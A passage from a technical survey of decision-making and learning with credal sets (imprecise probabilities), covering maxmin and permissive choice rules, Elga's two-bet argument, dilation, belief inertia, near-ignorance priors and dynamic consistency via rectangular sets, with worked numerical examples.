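The proof leads back to coherent lower previsions. On constant acts, certainty independence amounts to the ordinary independence axiom, so the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supplies u. Every act is exactly as good as some constant act, and the utility of that constant act serves as its value. Write I(a) for the value of an act whose utilities across the states are a. By certainty independence, multiplying a by a positive number multiplies I(a) by the same number, and adding a constant c to every entry of a adds c to I(a). If two acts have equal values, uncertainty aversion gives

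$$I(\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b) \ \ge\ \tfrac12 I(a) + \tfrac12 I(b).$$

If I(a) and I(b) differ, adding a suitable constant to b makes them equal. The constant raises both sides of the inequality by the same amount, so the inequality also holds for the original a and b, which makes I superadditive. Monotonicity ensures that I(a) is at least the smallest entry of a. I therefore satisfies all three axioms for a coherent lower prevision, and the credal set follows by a separation argument.

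The axioms concern only preferences, so the theorem derives the set of distributions 𝓜 and the maxmin rule together. It does not show that 𝓜 is the set of distributions that the evidence leaves open. Anna Mahtani's handbook chapter on imprecise probabilities describes Ellsberg's own rule as a weighted average of an option's expected utility under a best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the reasonable distributions. Suppose someone considers every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable, has 0.5 as a best estimate, and weights the two parts equally. A bet on red is then worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = $40, and this person values every bet as a maxmin agent with the interval [0.4, 0.6] would. The set in the theorem therefore reflects both how much the agent knows and how cautious it is.

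### Rules that leave several options open

The weak order axiom requires the agent to rank any two acts, and many defenders of credal sets reject it. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes indifference, a judgement that two options are equally good, from indecision, where the agent has made no such judgement. A small bonus added to one option breaks a tie between equally good options, but it may leave an undecided agent undecided. Three other rules allow for indecision by returning a list of acceptable options instead of a ranking.

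*E-admissibility*, Isaac Levi's rule, accepts an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. *Maximality*, which Walley favoured, accepts an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution. It resembles Amartya Sen's treatment of choice with incomplete preferences. *Interval dominance* accepts an option unless its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative.

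Suppose the probability of an event E lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Option A pays 1 if E happens, B pays 1 if it doesn't, and C pays 0.35 for sure. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use nearly the same three options to distinguish the decision rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Adding option D, which pays 1.1 if E happens and loses 0.3 if it doesn't, also separates interval dominance from the other rules.

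| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Maxmin | E-admissible | Maximal | Survives interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| D | 0.12 | 0.68 | no | no | no | yes |

A maxmin agent chooses C, although C is not the best option under any distribution in the set. Whatever the probability of E, either A or B has an expected value of at least 0.5. C is still maximal, because neither A nor B has a higher expected value than C under every distribution in the set. A's expected value falls below C's 0.35 when E is improbable, and B's does when E is probable.

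The expected value of A exceeds that of D by 0.3 − 0.4p, where p is the probability of E. This difference is positive throughout the interval, so D is not maximal. D survives interval dominance because that rule compares D at its best, when p = 0.7, with the other options at their worst. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) considers the list of surviving options arguably too long, but recommends interval dominance as a quick first filter because it never removes a maximal option. He also proves that every E-admissible option and every maxmin option is maximal.

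If evidence narrows the credal set, the permissive rules can remove options from their lists but never add any. A maxmin agent, however, may switch to an option it had rejected. If the interval in the example shrinks to [0.4, 0.6], the lowest expected values of A and B rise to 0.4, and the agent chooses one of them over C.

A permissive rule can leave the agent with several options, and it must still choose one. In the example, only A and B are E-admissible, and adding a bonus of 0.01 to A does not rule out B. Levi's full theory adds further criteria for choosing among the E-admissible options, such as how secure each one is, but A and B are equally secure here, so security does not break the tie.

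### What a coin flip is worth

The picture changes if the agent can flip a fair coin and take A on heads and B on tails. This pays 0.5 on average whatever the probability of E:

$$\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 (1-p) = \tfrac12.$$

The coin flip beats C under every distribution in the set, so C is no longer maximal, and a maxmin agent prefers the flip to every other option. Troffaes gives a similar example in which a mixture of two options makes the maxmin choice no longer maximal, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that the choice was optimal before the mixture was added. Mixtures cannot rule out an E-admissible option in this way, because it is best under some distribution, and no mixture of its rivals can do better under that distribution.

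Schervish and colleagues restate a theorem by Walley that the maximal options and the E-admissible ones are the same if the credal set is closed and the agent can choose any mixture of its options. Maxmin options are always maximal, so under these conditions a maxmin agent chooses an option that is best under some distribution in its credal set. In the example, that distribution gives E a probability of one half.

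Maxmin nevertheless treats mixtures oddly. Schervish and colleagues point out that if neither of two options is E-admissible, a mixture of them isn't either. By contrast, a maxmin agent that rejects both A and B in favour of C can still reject C in favour of a coin flip between A and B.

This assumes that the probability of E does not depend on how the coin lands. Troffaes describes maxmin as the best an agent can do in a game against nature, where nature picks the worst distribution for the agent. If nature has to pick before the coin lands, the flip guarantees 0.5. If nature can pick afterwards, it makes E improbable when the agent gets A and probable when the agent gets B, so the flip is worth only 0.3. The same happens with a robust hypothesis that gives each action a separate credal set, because nothing links the worst case for one action to the worst case for another. In both cases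 randomising gains the agent nothing, and C is again the maxmin choice. Even when the flip is worth 0.5 in advance, the agent holds an option worth only 0.3 once the coin lands. If it can still change its mind, it will want to exchange that option for C, which raises the problem of keeping to a plan.

### Arguments for a single distribution

Several classical arguments conclude that a rational agent has no use for a credal set. The oldest are the representation theorems for expected utility, which show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must act as if it had one probability distribution. Each of the rules above violates at least one of those axioms. Maxmin ranks all options, as the completeness axiom requires, but violates full independence, while E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance violate completeness.

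Completeness is easier to reject than independence. Kaplan argues that someone whose preferences are complete and satisfy the other axioms has assigned a definite probability to every hypothesis, even where the evidence is too thin to justify one. A common objection is that an agent always ends up doing something, so its choice reveals a preference, but choices can distinguish indecision from indifference, as the small bonus shows. Rejecting independence is harder to defend because it allows the reversal in the coin flip example, and the defence depends on whether hedges really are valuable.

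*Complete class* arguments, which go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions, do not rely on axioms about preferences. Schervish and colleagues prove a result of this kind for finitely many states. If an option is not best under any distribution in a closed credal set, then some mixture of the options that are best under at least one of those distributions has higher expected utility under all of them. When the set contains all distributions, the mixture has higher expected utility in every state. According to this argument, an agent that wants to avoid such options may as well pick a prior and maximise expected utility.

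The theorem requires much less than that. Levi's rule satisfies it because an E-admissible option is, by definition, best under some distribution. Maximality and maxmin can both select C, but only when the coin flip is unavailable, and then no available option beats C everywhere. When all mixtures are available, both rules comply with the theorem. Interval dominance is the exception because it retains D even though A is better throughout the credal set.

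The argument is stronger when the agent makes several decisions. Suppose a maxmin agent with t = 0.1 may either bet on red from the unknown urn or take $45, and may then either bet on black or take another $45, with both bets on the same ball. If it considers each choice in isolation, it values each bet at $40, so it takes the money both times and ends with $90. Betting on both colours would have won $100 for certain. Each decision is optimal under some prior, but no single prior supports both, because the first requires a probability of red of at most 0.45 and the second requires at least 0.55.

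A maxmin agent that evaluates the two choices together does not make this mistake. The two bets together guarantee $100, the two sure payments together guarantee $90, and one bet and one sure payment have a lowest expected value of $40 + $45 = $85, so the agent places both bets. This plan is also optimal under a single prior, for example one that gives red a probability of one half. But that prior depends on which options were available, and the agent can find it only after working out the maxmin plan, so it could not have started with that prior instead of the credal set.

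### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) uses a similar pair of choices to argue against all imprecise beliefs. An agent thinks the probability of rain tomorrow lies between 0.1 and 0.8. It knows in advance that it will be offered two bets in quick succession and will learn nothing about the weather in between. The first bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

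Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so declining both is worse whatever the weather. An agent with a precise probability never declines both, because the first bet is favourable when the probability of rain is below 0.6 and the second is favourable when it is above 0.4. For the imprecise agent, the expected value of the first bet ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10. Taken one at a time, each bet is optional under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, so an agent that follows these rules may decline both. Elga considers this plainly irrational and concludes that rational agents have precise probabilities.

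He anticipates several repairs. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its interval, but it would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and a precise price is no easier to justify from limited evidence than a precise probability. It could instead narrow its beliefs to fit its actions, so that declining the first bet leaves it with the interval [0.6, 0.8] and a reason to accept the second. But then an agent that put on a raincoat would have to become confident of rain without any new evidence.

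The agent could also keep its beliefs unchanged and plan to accept the second bet if it declines the first. Elga objects that an agent that cares only about money faces the same payoffs from the second bet whether or not it saw the first, so its earlier decision cannot affect what is rational now. This is the weakest step, because it presupposes that an agent should assess each choice without regard to earlier ones. If the agent instead compares the four complete plans at the outset, all the rules exclude declining both bets, since accepting both yields a certain $5, which is better than nothing under every distribution. The agent then needs some way to make itself stick to the plan it picked.

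Others accept declining both bets, the behaviour that Elga finds absurd. Levi thought that an agent with indeterminate beliefs need not optimise with respect to the same distribution in two different choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also note that Elga's reasoning would equally show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong. Elga himself says he has no further argument against someone who thinks declining both bets is rational. The only harm to the agent is a missed gain. Schervish and colleagues prove that under maxmin, E-admissibility and maximality, no finite combination of bets that the agent strictly favours over not betting can produce a sure loss.

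Elga's original list of refuted rules included maxmin, but Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrew the charge for agents that look ahead. If such an agent has accepted the first bet, it will accept the second, because accepting secures $5 while declining leaves a lowest expected value of −$5. If it has declined the first bet, it will also decline the second, which has a lowest expected value of −$7.50 on its own. The agent foresees both outcomes when it is offered the first bet, and accepts because $5 is better than nothing. A maxmin agent that considers only the current bet still declines both. Elga also notes that a maxmin agent that looks ahead will sometimes pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

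## Can an agent with a credal set learn from evidence?

An agent with a credal set usually learns by conditioning. When it observes an event, it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, and the results form its new credal set. The agent in the earlier example had a triangle of distributions over a, b and c, with corners (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If it learns that b did not happen, the probability of a becomes 6/7 at the first corner, 2/3 at the second and 2/7 at the third. The gamble that pays 10 on a, 0 on b and −5 on c then has expected values of 7.86, 5 and −0.71, so its lower prevision falls from −0.5 to −0.71.

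Walley derived the same update from prices. Write $I_B$ for the gamble that pays 1 if B happens and 0 otherwise. An agent that agrees to buy f for a price μ, with the deal called off unless B happens, has a net gain of $I_B(f-\mu)$. Its conditional lower prevision $\underline{P}(f \mid B)$ is the price μ that solves

$$\underline{P}\big(I_B\,(f-\mu)\big) = 0.$$

This is the *generalised Bayes rule*. In the example, the third corner is the worst for the called-off purchase, with an expected gain of 0.2(10 − μ) + 0.5(−5 − μ) = −0.5 − 0.7μ, which is zero at μ = −0.71. De Cooman and Zaffalon explain in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* that conditional and unconditional prices must satisfy this rule to be coherent. If B has a lower probability above zero, the rule's equation has exactly one solution, the lowest conditional expected value over the credal set.

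### Evidence with lower probability zero

If some distribution in the set gives B a probability of zero, the equation no longer determines the price. Under natural extension, the most cautious answer that coherence allows, the agent then prices f at its lowest payoff within B, as if it knew only that B had happened. Under *regular extension*, which is less cautious, the agent drops the distributions that gave B a probability of zero and conditions the rest on B.

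Suppose an agent considers three outcomes, a, b and c, and judges only that a is at least as probable as c. Its credal set includes the distribution that is certain of b, so "not b" has a lower probability of zero. When the agent learns that b did not happen, natural extension gives the gamble (10, 0, −5) a lower prevision of −5. Under regular extension, a still has a probability of at least one half, so the lower prevision is 2.5.

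If every distribution gives B a probability of zero, regular extension is vacuous too. Such zero probabilities are common with continuous quantities. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) gives the example of two variables with a joint normal distribution. Each exact value of the first has probability zero, yet the second has a normal distribution given that value. Sets of desirable gambles can represent such conditional beliefs directly. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) takes a similar approach for models built from local credal sets. It keeps the local set for a variable even when the whole model gives the observed circumstances an upper probability of zero.

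### Dilation

Conditioning can make an agent's beliefs less precise. Let H be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let G be an event independent of H with an unknown probability q. Let E be the event that H and G agree, so that either both happen or neither does. Then

$$P(E) = \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(H \mid E) = \frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12} = q, \qquad P(H \mid \text{not } E) = 1-q.$$

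If q can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of H is exactly 0.5 before the agent learns whether E happened. Afterwards, it can be anything from 0 to 1, whether or not E happened. This widening is called *dilation*. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman characterised the sets of distributions that are prone to it in 1993.

The philosopher Roger White used dilation to object to credal sets. In his example, an agent has no idea whether a proposition p is true, but a friend knows. The friend takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and paints over the original markings. The coin lands with "p" showing. It has therefore landed heads exactly if p is true, so an agent with a credal set widens its probability for heads from 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. White finds it absurd that this observation should change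 a belief about a fair coin. He adds that the agent knew its interval would widen whichever side came up, and so should have had the wide interval from the start.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to White's second point. The two observations produce the same interval for H but different credal sets. A distribution with q = 0.9 gives H a probability of 0.9 after E and 0.1 after not-E, which average to 0.5. Under every distribution in the set, the expected future probability of H therefore equals its present probability. There seems to be a conflict only if we look at the interval alone.

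H and E are independent only if q is exactly one half. Once the agent knows E, a bet on heads wins exactly when G is true, and the agent knows nothing about G. In White's story, the friend can tell which side is up as soon as the coin lands, and could offer tickets on heads for 0.5 only when the coin has landed tails and the tickets are worthless. A wide interval for heads protects the agent from buying them at that price.

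In *Respecting evidence*, Smith (2022) still considers dilation a defect. The philosopher James Joyce had defended it by tracing how each distribution responds to the coin, but Smith objects that this explains how the model produces its result without showing that the result is right. He prefers belief functions, with Dempster's rule for combining evidence. The agent assigns a mass of 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, without dividing either between p and not p. Seeing "p" leaves two possibilities, heads with p true and tails with p false. Each receives 0.5, so the belief in heads stays at 0.5.

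The same calculation also gives p a belief of exactly 0.5, and would have done so even if "not p" had come up. One toss of a fair coin turns complete ignorance about p into a precise probability, which is at least as strange as dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares the generalised Bayes rule with Dempster's rule and a third rule, and finds that avoiding dilation can expose an agent to sure loss instead.

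Dilation can also lead an agent to pay to avoid information. A classical result is that a Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free information before a decision, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with it. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 0.4. A maxmin agent values the purchase at 0.1 before it learns whether E happened. Afterwards the lowest expected value is −0.4, so it declines. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 0.1 to avoid learning whether E happened. An agent that could commit to its original plan would buy the ticket whatever it learned. Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning and decision with credal sets, modifies the update with this in mind.

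*Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) traces the failure of two standard postulates of belief revision to the same loss of precision. This loss can occur even when the new information is consistent with everything the agent believed. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997) showed in *Divisive conditioning* that in some models dilation persists even as the sample grows without limit.

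### Belief inertia

A second problem is that evidence may not change an agent's probability interval at all, which is called *belief inertia*. If the prior probability of a hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1, so does its posterior probability, because Bayes' rule leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and maps the values between them continuously.

It also occurs when no distribution in the set is dogmatic. A *Beta prior*, written Beta(a, b), describes beliefs about a coin's unknown bias and works roughly as if the agent had already seen a heads and b tails. After y heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

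$$\frac{a+y}{a+b+n}.$$

Under any single Beta prior, the agent's estimate converges to the coin's true bias. But suppose the credal set contains every Beta prior, and the agent sees a thousand heads in a row. Beta(1, 1,000,000) still gives the next head a probability of only about 0.001, and Beta(1, b) with a larger b gives even less. The interval for the probability of heads is therefore still (0, 1), as it was before the first toss.

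Joyce accepts this result because he thinks someone who knows nothing about a coin doesn't know how to learn from its tosses either. He also mentions a possible repair, admitting only priors whose initial probability of heads lies in some narrower interval. Vallinder (2018), in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proved that this repair fails, because for any data and any value inside the chosen interval, some admissible Beta prior gives heads that probability after updating on the data. With an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, Beta(15200, 64800) starts at 0.19 and reaches only 0.20 after a thousand heads in a row.

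How slowly a prior changes with evidence depends on the sum a + b, so this sum needs an upper limit. Vallinder suggests that limiting the ratio of a to b would allow learning, but this restricts only the initial probability of heads, so his own theorem still applies.

His broader argument is about the view that a credal set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence arrives, almost no distribution is ruled out. The principle that beliefs should match known chances restricts only conditional probabilities, so every proposition that could be true or false starts with the full interval from 0 to 1. To narrow an interval by learning a chance, reasoning from the symmetry of a coin or trusting an expert, the agent would first need some confidence in other propositions, such as that the time of day doesn't affect coin tosses or that the expert really is one.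 Those propositions start with the full interval too, so the agent stays maximally imprecise about everything that its evidence neither proves nor refutes.

This is a strong objection to the idea that evidence alone can determine a credal set, but not to credal sets chosen partly for their ability to learn. Vallinder himself says that any view that avoids inertia has to go beyond the evidence, and a precise Bayesian does the same when choosing a prior.

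### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* of 1996 limits the sum directly. For a coin, it contains the Beta priors with a + b equal to a fixed number s. (With more than two outcomes, Dirichlet priors take the place of Beta priors.) Letting a range between 0 and s gives the interval

$$\left[\frac{y}{n+s},\ \frac{y+s}{n+s}\right]$$

for the next toss. Before any tosses, this is [0, 1]. With s = 2 and 8 heads in 10 tosses, it is [8/12, 10/12], or about [0.667, 0.833]. A thousand heads in a row give [0.998, 1]. The width is s/(n + s), so s determines how fast the agent becomes precise. The lower probability of heads on the first toss is zero, and de Cooman and Zaffalon note that the model therefore needs regular extension, since natural extension would leave every interval vacuous.

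Statisticians call such a set a *near-ignorance* prior, because it is vacuous about each toss but not about everything. The probability that the first two tosses differ is 2ab/(s(s + 1)). With s = 2 this is at most one third, so before seeing any data the agent is at least two-thirds confident that the first two tosses will match. The agent can learn because it starts with opinions like this about how tosses relate to one another.

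### Noisy and missing observations

The remedy fails if the agent cannot see the tosses. Suppose it relies on a sensor that reports each toss correctly 99% of the time. As a approaches 0, the prior puts almost all its weight on coins that practically never land heads. One head that the agent sees rules such a coin out, but a report of heads could be a sensor error. However many heads the sensor reports, a small enough a makes errors the better explanation. The same happens with reports of tails at the other extreme, so the interval for the next toss stays at [0, 1].

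In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009), Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues proved a general condition under which this happens to variables that an agent can observe only indirectly. They argue that such variables are by far the most common case in practice, and consider their results strong evidence against using near-ignorance priors in real statistical problems. An agent with imperfect sensors can still learn if a and b both have a minimum above zero, but then its initial interval is not vacuous.

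Missing data can have a similar effect. De Cooman and Zaffalon consider a patient with a 99% chance of being healthy and a test that is always right. If results go missing only when they are positive, a patient whose result is missing is certainly ill, so it can be wrong to stay at 99%. If we know nothing about why results go missing, the probability that the patient is healthy could be anything from 0 to 1. They regard this as a necessary consequence of that ignorance and advise finding out more about how results go missing.

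### Discarding distributions that predicted badly

Another approach to inertia is to remove distributions that gave the evidence a low probability. Regular extension removes only those that gave it probability zero. Under *maximum likelihood updating*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability, and conditions those. *Alpha-cut* is a compromise in which the agent chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and discards every distribution that gave the evidence less than α times that highest probability.

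*Calibration*, which comes from the work of Henry Kyburg and Jon Williamson, does not use the prior set. For a coin, the agent uses a confidence interval, which is the range of biases that a statistical test does not reject. The significance level γ sets how readily the test rejects a bias.

The table compares the intervals for the next toss. For maximum likelihood and alpha-cut, the initial set contains every fixed bias from 0 to 1.

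| Method | After 1 head | After 8 heads in 10 tosses | After 1,000 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning all Beta priors | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | [0.33, 1] | [0.67, 0.83] | [0.998, 1] |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Alpha-cut, α = 0.75 | [0.75, 1] | [0.69, 0.88] | [0.9997, 1] |
| Calibration, γ = 0.5 | [0.25, 1] | [0.64, 0.90] | [0.999, 1] |

Maximum likelihood updating overreacts, since one head makes the agent certain that the next toss will land heads. Alpha-cut updating also overreacts, but less. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that with α = 0.75, a single head is enough to rule out a fair coin. A lower α avoids this for coins but not for dice, because a fair die gives any particular face a probability of only one sixth. Calibration does not rule out the fair coin after one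 head.

### A test with simulated coins

Peden and colleagues also tested these methods in simulation. Each test used a coin with a fixed bias of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and lasted 1,000 games. In each game, the agent saw four new tosses, learned the randomly chosen price of a ticket that pays 1 on heads, and then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained. The benchmark was a precise Bayesian with a Beta(1, 1) prior. The agents with intervals gave a weight of 3/4 to an option's highest expected payoff and 1/4 to its lowest, because this optimistic rule had done best on the task in earlier studies.

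With a credal set that ranged from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), ordinary conditioning matched the precise Bayesian when the bias was moderate and did worse when the bias was extreme. Alpha-cut with α = 0.75 did no better than ordinary conditioning. Calibration started from [0, 1] and still matched the precise Bayesian, but only with the optimistic rule (or one that led to the same choices) and a significance level of 0.5, which is far above what scientists normally use.

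In one example, an agent with a credal set loses money by betting on a coin with bias 0.9 towards heads. The coin has landed heads in 8 of 9 tosses, and a ticket on heads costs 0.7. A precise Bayesian assigns probability 0.82 to heads on the next toss and bets on heads. The agent with a credal set has the interval [0.08, 0.98] for the same probability, and the optimistic rule leads it to bet on tails. Peden and colleagues describe this dilemma: if the set is wide enough to express the agent's initial ignorance, the agent learns too slowly to bet well.

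The example depends heavily on the choice of set, however. Both extreme priors have a + b = 100, so the agent learns about as slowly as one using an imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 100. With s = 2, the interval after the same nine tosses is [0.73, 0.91]. The bet on heads is then favourable under every distribution in the set, although this agent began with an even wider interval.

The results for alpha-cut need a further qualification, because the simulation used a different rule from the definition. Alpha-cut discards distributions that predicted the past tosses badly, but the simulated agent instead raised the lower probability of each event to at least 0.75 times its upper probability, separately for heads and tails. After three heads and one tail, this gave heads a probability of at least 0.736 and tails at least 0.721, which no distribution can satisfy. An agent with these beliefs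 would buy a ticket on each side for 0.6 and lose 0.2 for certain. Peden and colleagues also found that such an agent, starting from a vacuous set, moves to [0.75, 1] after one head and stays there however many heads follow. Neither fault affects alpha-cut as defined, because the agent then has a single set for all events and, as the table shows, keeps learning from further heads.

The task also favours the precise Bayesian, because each coin has a fixed bias and the Beta(1, 1) prior covers all of these biases. Since the problem is realizable, the simulation does not test how any of these methods would perform on a sequence that no fixed bias describes, such as the strictly alternating one. To handle such a sequence, an agent has to learn which robust hypotheses are true, and a set of priors over fixed biases contains no robust hypotheses that would help.

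## Can such an agent keep to its own plans?

As we saw with dilation and Elga's two bets, maxmin agents can abandon choices that looked best at the outset. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. The agent prefers one plan to another at the start, then reverses that preference partway through, although it foresaw everything that could happen. The problem can arise with only three outcomes, as in another of Ellsberg's urns.

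### The three-colour urn

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and each of the other 60 is black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If q is the probability of black, the credal set contains the distributions (1/3, q, 2/3 − q) over red, black and yellow, with q anywhere from 0 to 2/3. One ticket pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow, and another pays 1 if it is red or yellow. Their expected values are

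$$q + \left(\tfrac23 - q\right) = \tfrac23 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac13 + \left(\tfrac23 - q\right) = 1 - q.$$

The lowest values are 2/3 and 1/3, so a maxmin agent prefers the black-or-yellow ticket.

Someone now draws a ball and tells the agent that it is not yellow. The agent conditions every distribution in its set on this information. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lowest value of the black-or-yellow ticket is now 0, and that of the red-or-yellow ticket is 1/3, so the agent wants to switch. If the ball had been yellow, both tickets would have paid 1. The agent therefore starts with a strict preference for the black-or-yellow ticket, but would not have that preference after either answer.

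The agent reverses its preference because it loses a hedge. Fewer black balls mean more yellow ones, so before the draw, a ticket that pays on black or yellow is protected against there being few black balls. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the ticket can pay only on black, and that protection is gone. Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, an axiom of expected utility theory, rules out such reversals by requiring an agent to ignore any outcome in which its options pay the same.

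An agent that doesn't foresee the reversal can lose money in every outcome. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, give an example like this one. The agent can have the red-or-yellow ticket for free, or pay a small fee for the black-or-yellow ticket with the right to swap it for the first if the ball isn't yellow. It pays the fee, intending to keep the ticket, but swaps when it hears "not yellow". It has then paid for a ticket it could have had for free. In the published version, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), they conclude that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd.

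Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the behaviour reflects trade-offs. An agent would like to be free to have any attitude to ambiguity, to be dynamically consistent, and to choose at each point by considering only what can still happen (*consequentialism*). It can have any two in full but not all three. Each of the main responses to the urn drops a different one.

### Planning with foresight

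An agent can accept that its preferences will change and plan around this. It works backwards, predicts what it will choose after each observation, and picks the best plan among those it will carry out. Such an agent never pays the fee in the ticket example, because it knows it would make the exchange.

As in the dilation example, an agent that foresees its own later choices may prefer not to receive some information. Suppose the agent may choose its ticket now or wait until it has learned whether the ball is yellow. Choosing now is worth 2/3. If it waits and learns that the ball is not yellow, it will choose red, so waiting is worth only 1/3, and the agent would pay up to 1/3 to avoid the information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein remark that a statistician who preferred not to look at the available data should be embarrassed.

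Siniscalchi answers that when the agent pays to avoid information, it is paying for commitment. If it could bind itself to a plan, more information could never hurt, because the plan could be to ignore it. He varies the example so that the information is useful. Without the information, the agent can choose a bet that wins on red or yellow, worth 1/3 at worst, or a bet on black alone, worth 0 at worst. With it, the agent can choose separately after each answer. If it could commit to black after "not yellow" and to the winning bet after "yellow", it would secure 2/3. But after "not yellow" it will choose red, so it secures only 1/3. The information would add 1/3 if the agent could commit, but it loses that 1/3 because it can't, and so does no better than without the information.

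Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may reasonably flush away cigarettes, because reflection won't remove a craving. A model of uncertainty is different, because the agent made it and can change it. Siniscalchi replies that an agent unhappy with the choices its model leads to would already have dropped the model, so critics who still object are expressing their own tastes. This is a fair defence of a person who has thought the matter through and is content. It helps much less with the design of a learning agent, because the designer is still choosing the preferences. An agent relying on foresight alone can also lose half the value of the best plan, judged by its own initial standard.

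### Rectangular sets

The reversal cannot occur if the credal set has the right shape. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) looked for a maxmin agent whose value for a plan can be computed by backward induction. They found that the set has to be *rectangular*. Suppose the agent will first learn whether an event E happened. Take any three distributions m, p and p′ in the set. Rectangularity requires the set to contain

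$$m(E)\,p(\,\cdot \mid E) + m(\text{not } E)\,p'(\,\cdot \mid \text{not } E)$$

as well. In other words, nature can choose the odds of the first observation from one distribution and the odds of what follows from others. With more steps, the same condition applies after every history.

Epstein and Schneider proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the maxmin axioms after every history, along with some milder assumptions, those preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the agent's set of distributions is rectangular and the agent updates by conditioning each distribution in it. The theorem also assumes that every distribution in the set gives every outcome a positive probability.

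The urn's credal set is not rectangular when the agent learns whether the ball is yellow. The probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 + q, which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of red given "not yellow" also ranges from 1/3 to 1. In the original set, the product of these two probabilities is always 1/3. The smallest rectangular set containing it lets them vary separately, so the probability of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

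| Credal set | Lowest value of black or yellow | Lowest value of red or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before the draw | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Rectangular, before the draw | 0 | 1/3 |
| Either set, after "not yellow" | 0 | 1/3 |

The enlarged set makes the agent consistent by giving it the later preference from the start. Epstein and Schneider use a narrower urn, where the probability of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2 so that their theorem applies. Enlarging the set reverses the ranking there too, changing the values from 2/3 and 1/2 to 4/9 and 1/2. They acknowledge that dynamic consistency is problematic in examples like this one.

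Epstein and Schneider think rectangularity is natural in many other settings. If the agent's uncertainty is about each next step, any choice of one-step credal sets generates exactly one rectangular set. Their simplest example is a random walk whose chance of moving up lies in the same interval at every step, whatever happened before. Robust Markov decision processes, in which nature picks each transition distribution from a set, can have the same structure. Epstein and Schneider also distinguish the set of probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences, which may be larger because it builds in backward induction. On that reading, an agent with the enlarged set still remembers how many balls are red, even though it bets as if it had forgotten.

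Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If it learns whether the ball is red, the urn's original set is already rectangular, because the probability of red is fixed and the split between black and yellow is completely open. Al-Najjar and Weinstein check each case and object that a theory of rational choice should handle whatever information the agent receives. The restriction also extends beyond maxmin. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard monotonicity condition, any agent that evaluates streams of consumption recursively must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that its attitude to ambiguity stays the same when every option improves by the same amount of utility.

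### Keeping to the initial plan

The remaining option is to choose the best complete plan before the draw and carry it out. The agent then keeps the black-or-yellow ticket after learning "not yellow", even though it would prefer the other ticket if it conditioned its credal set. It gives up consequentialism, because what yellow would have paid still affects its choice between red and black.

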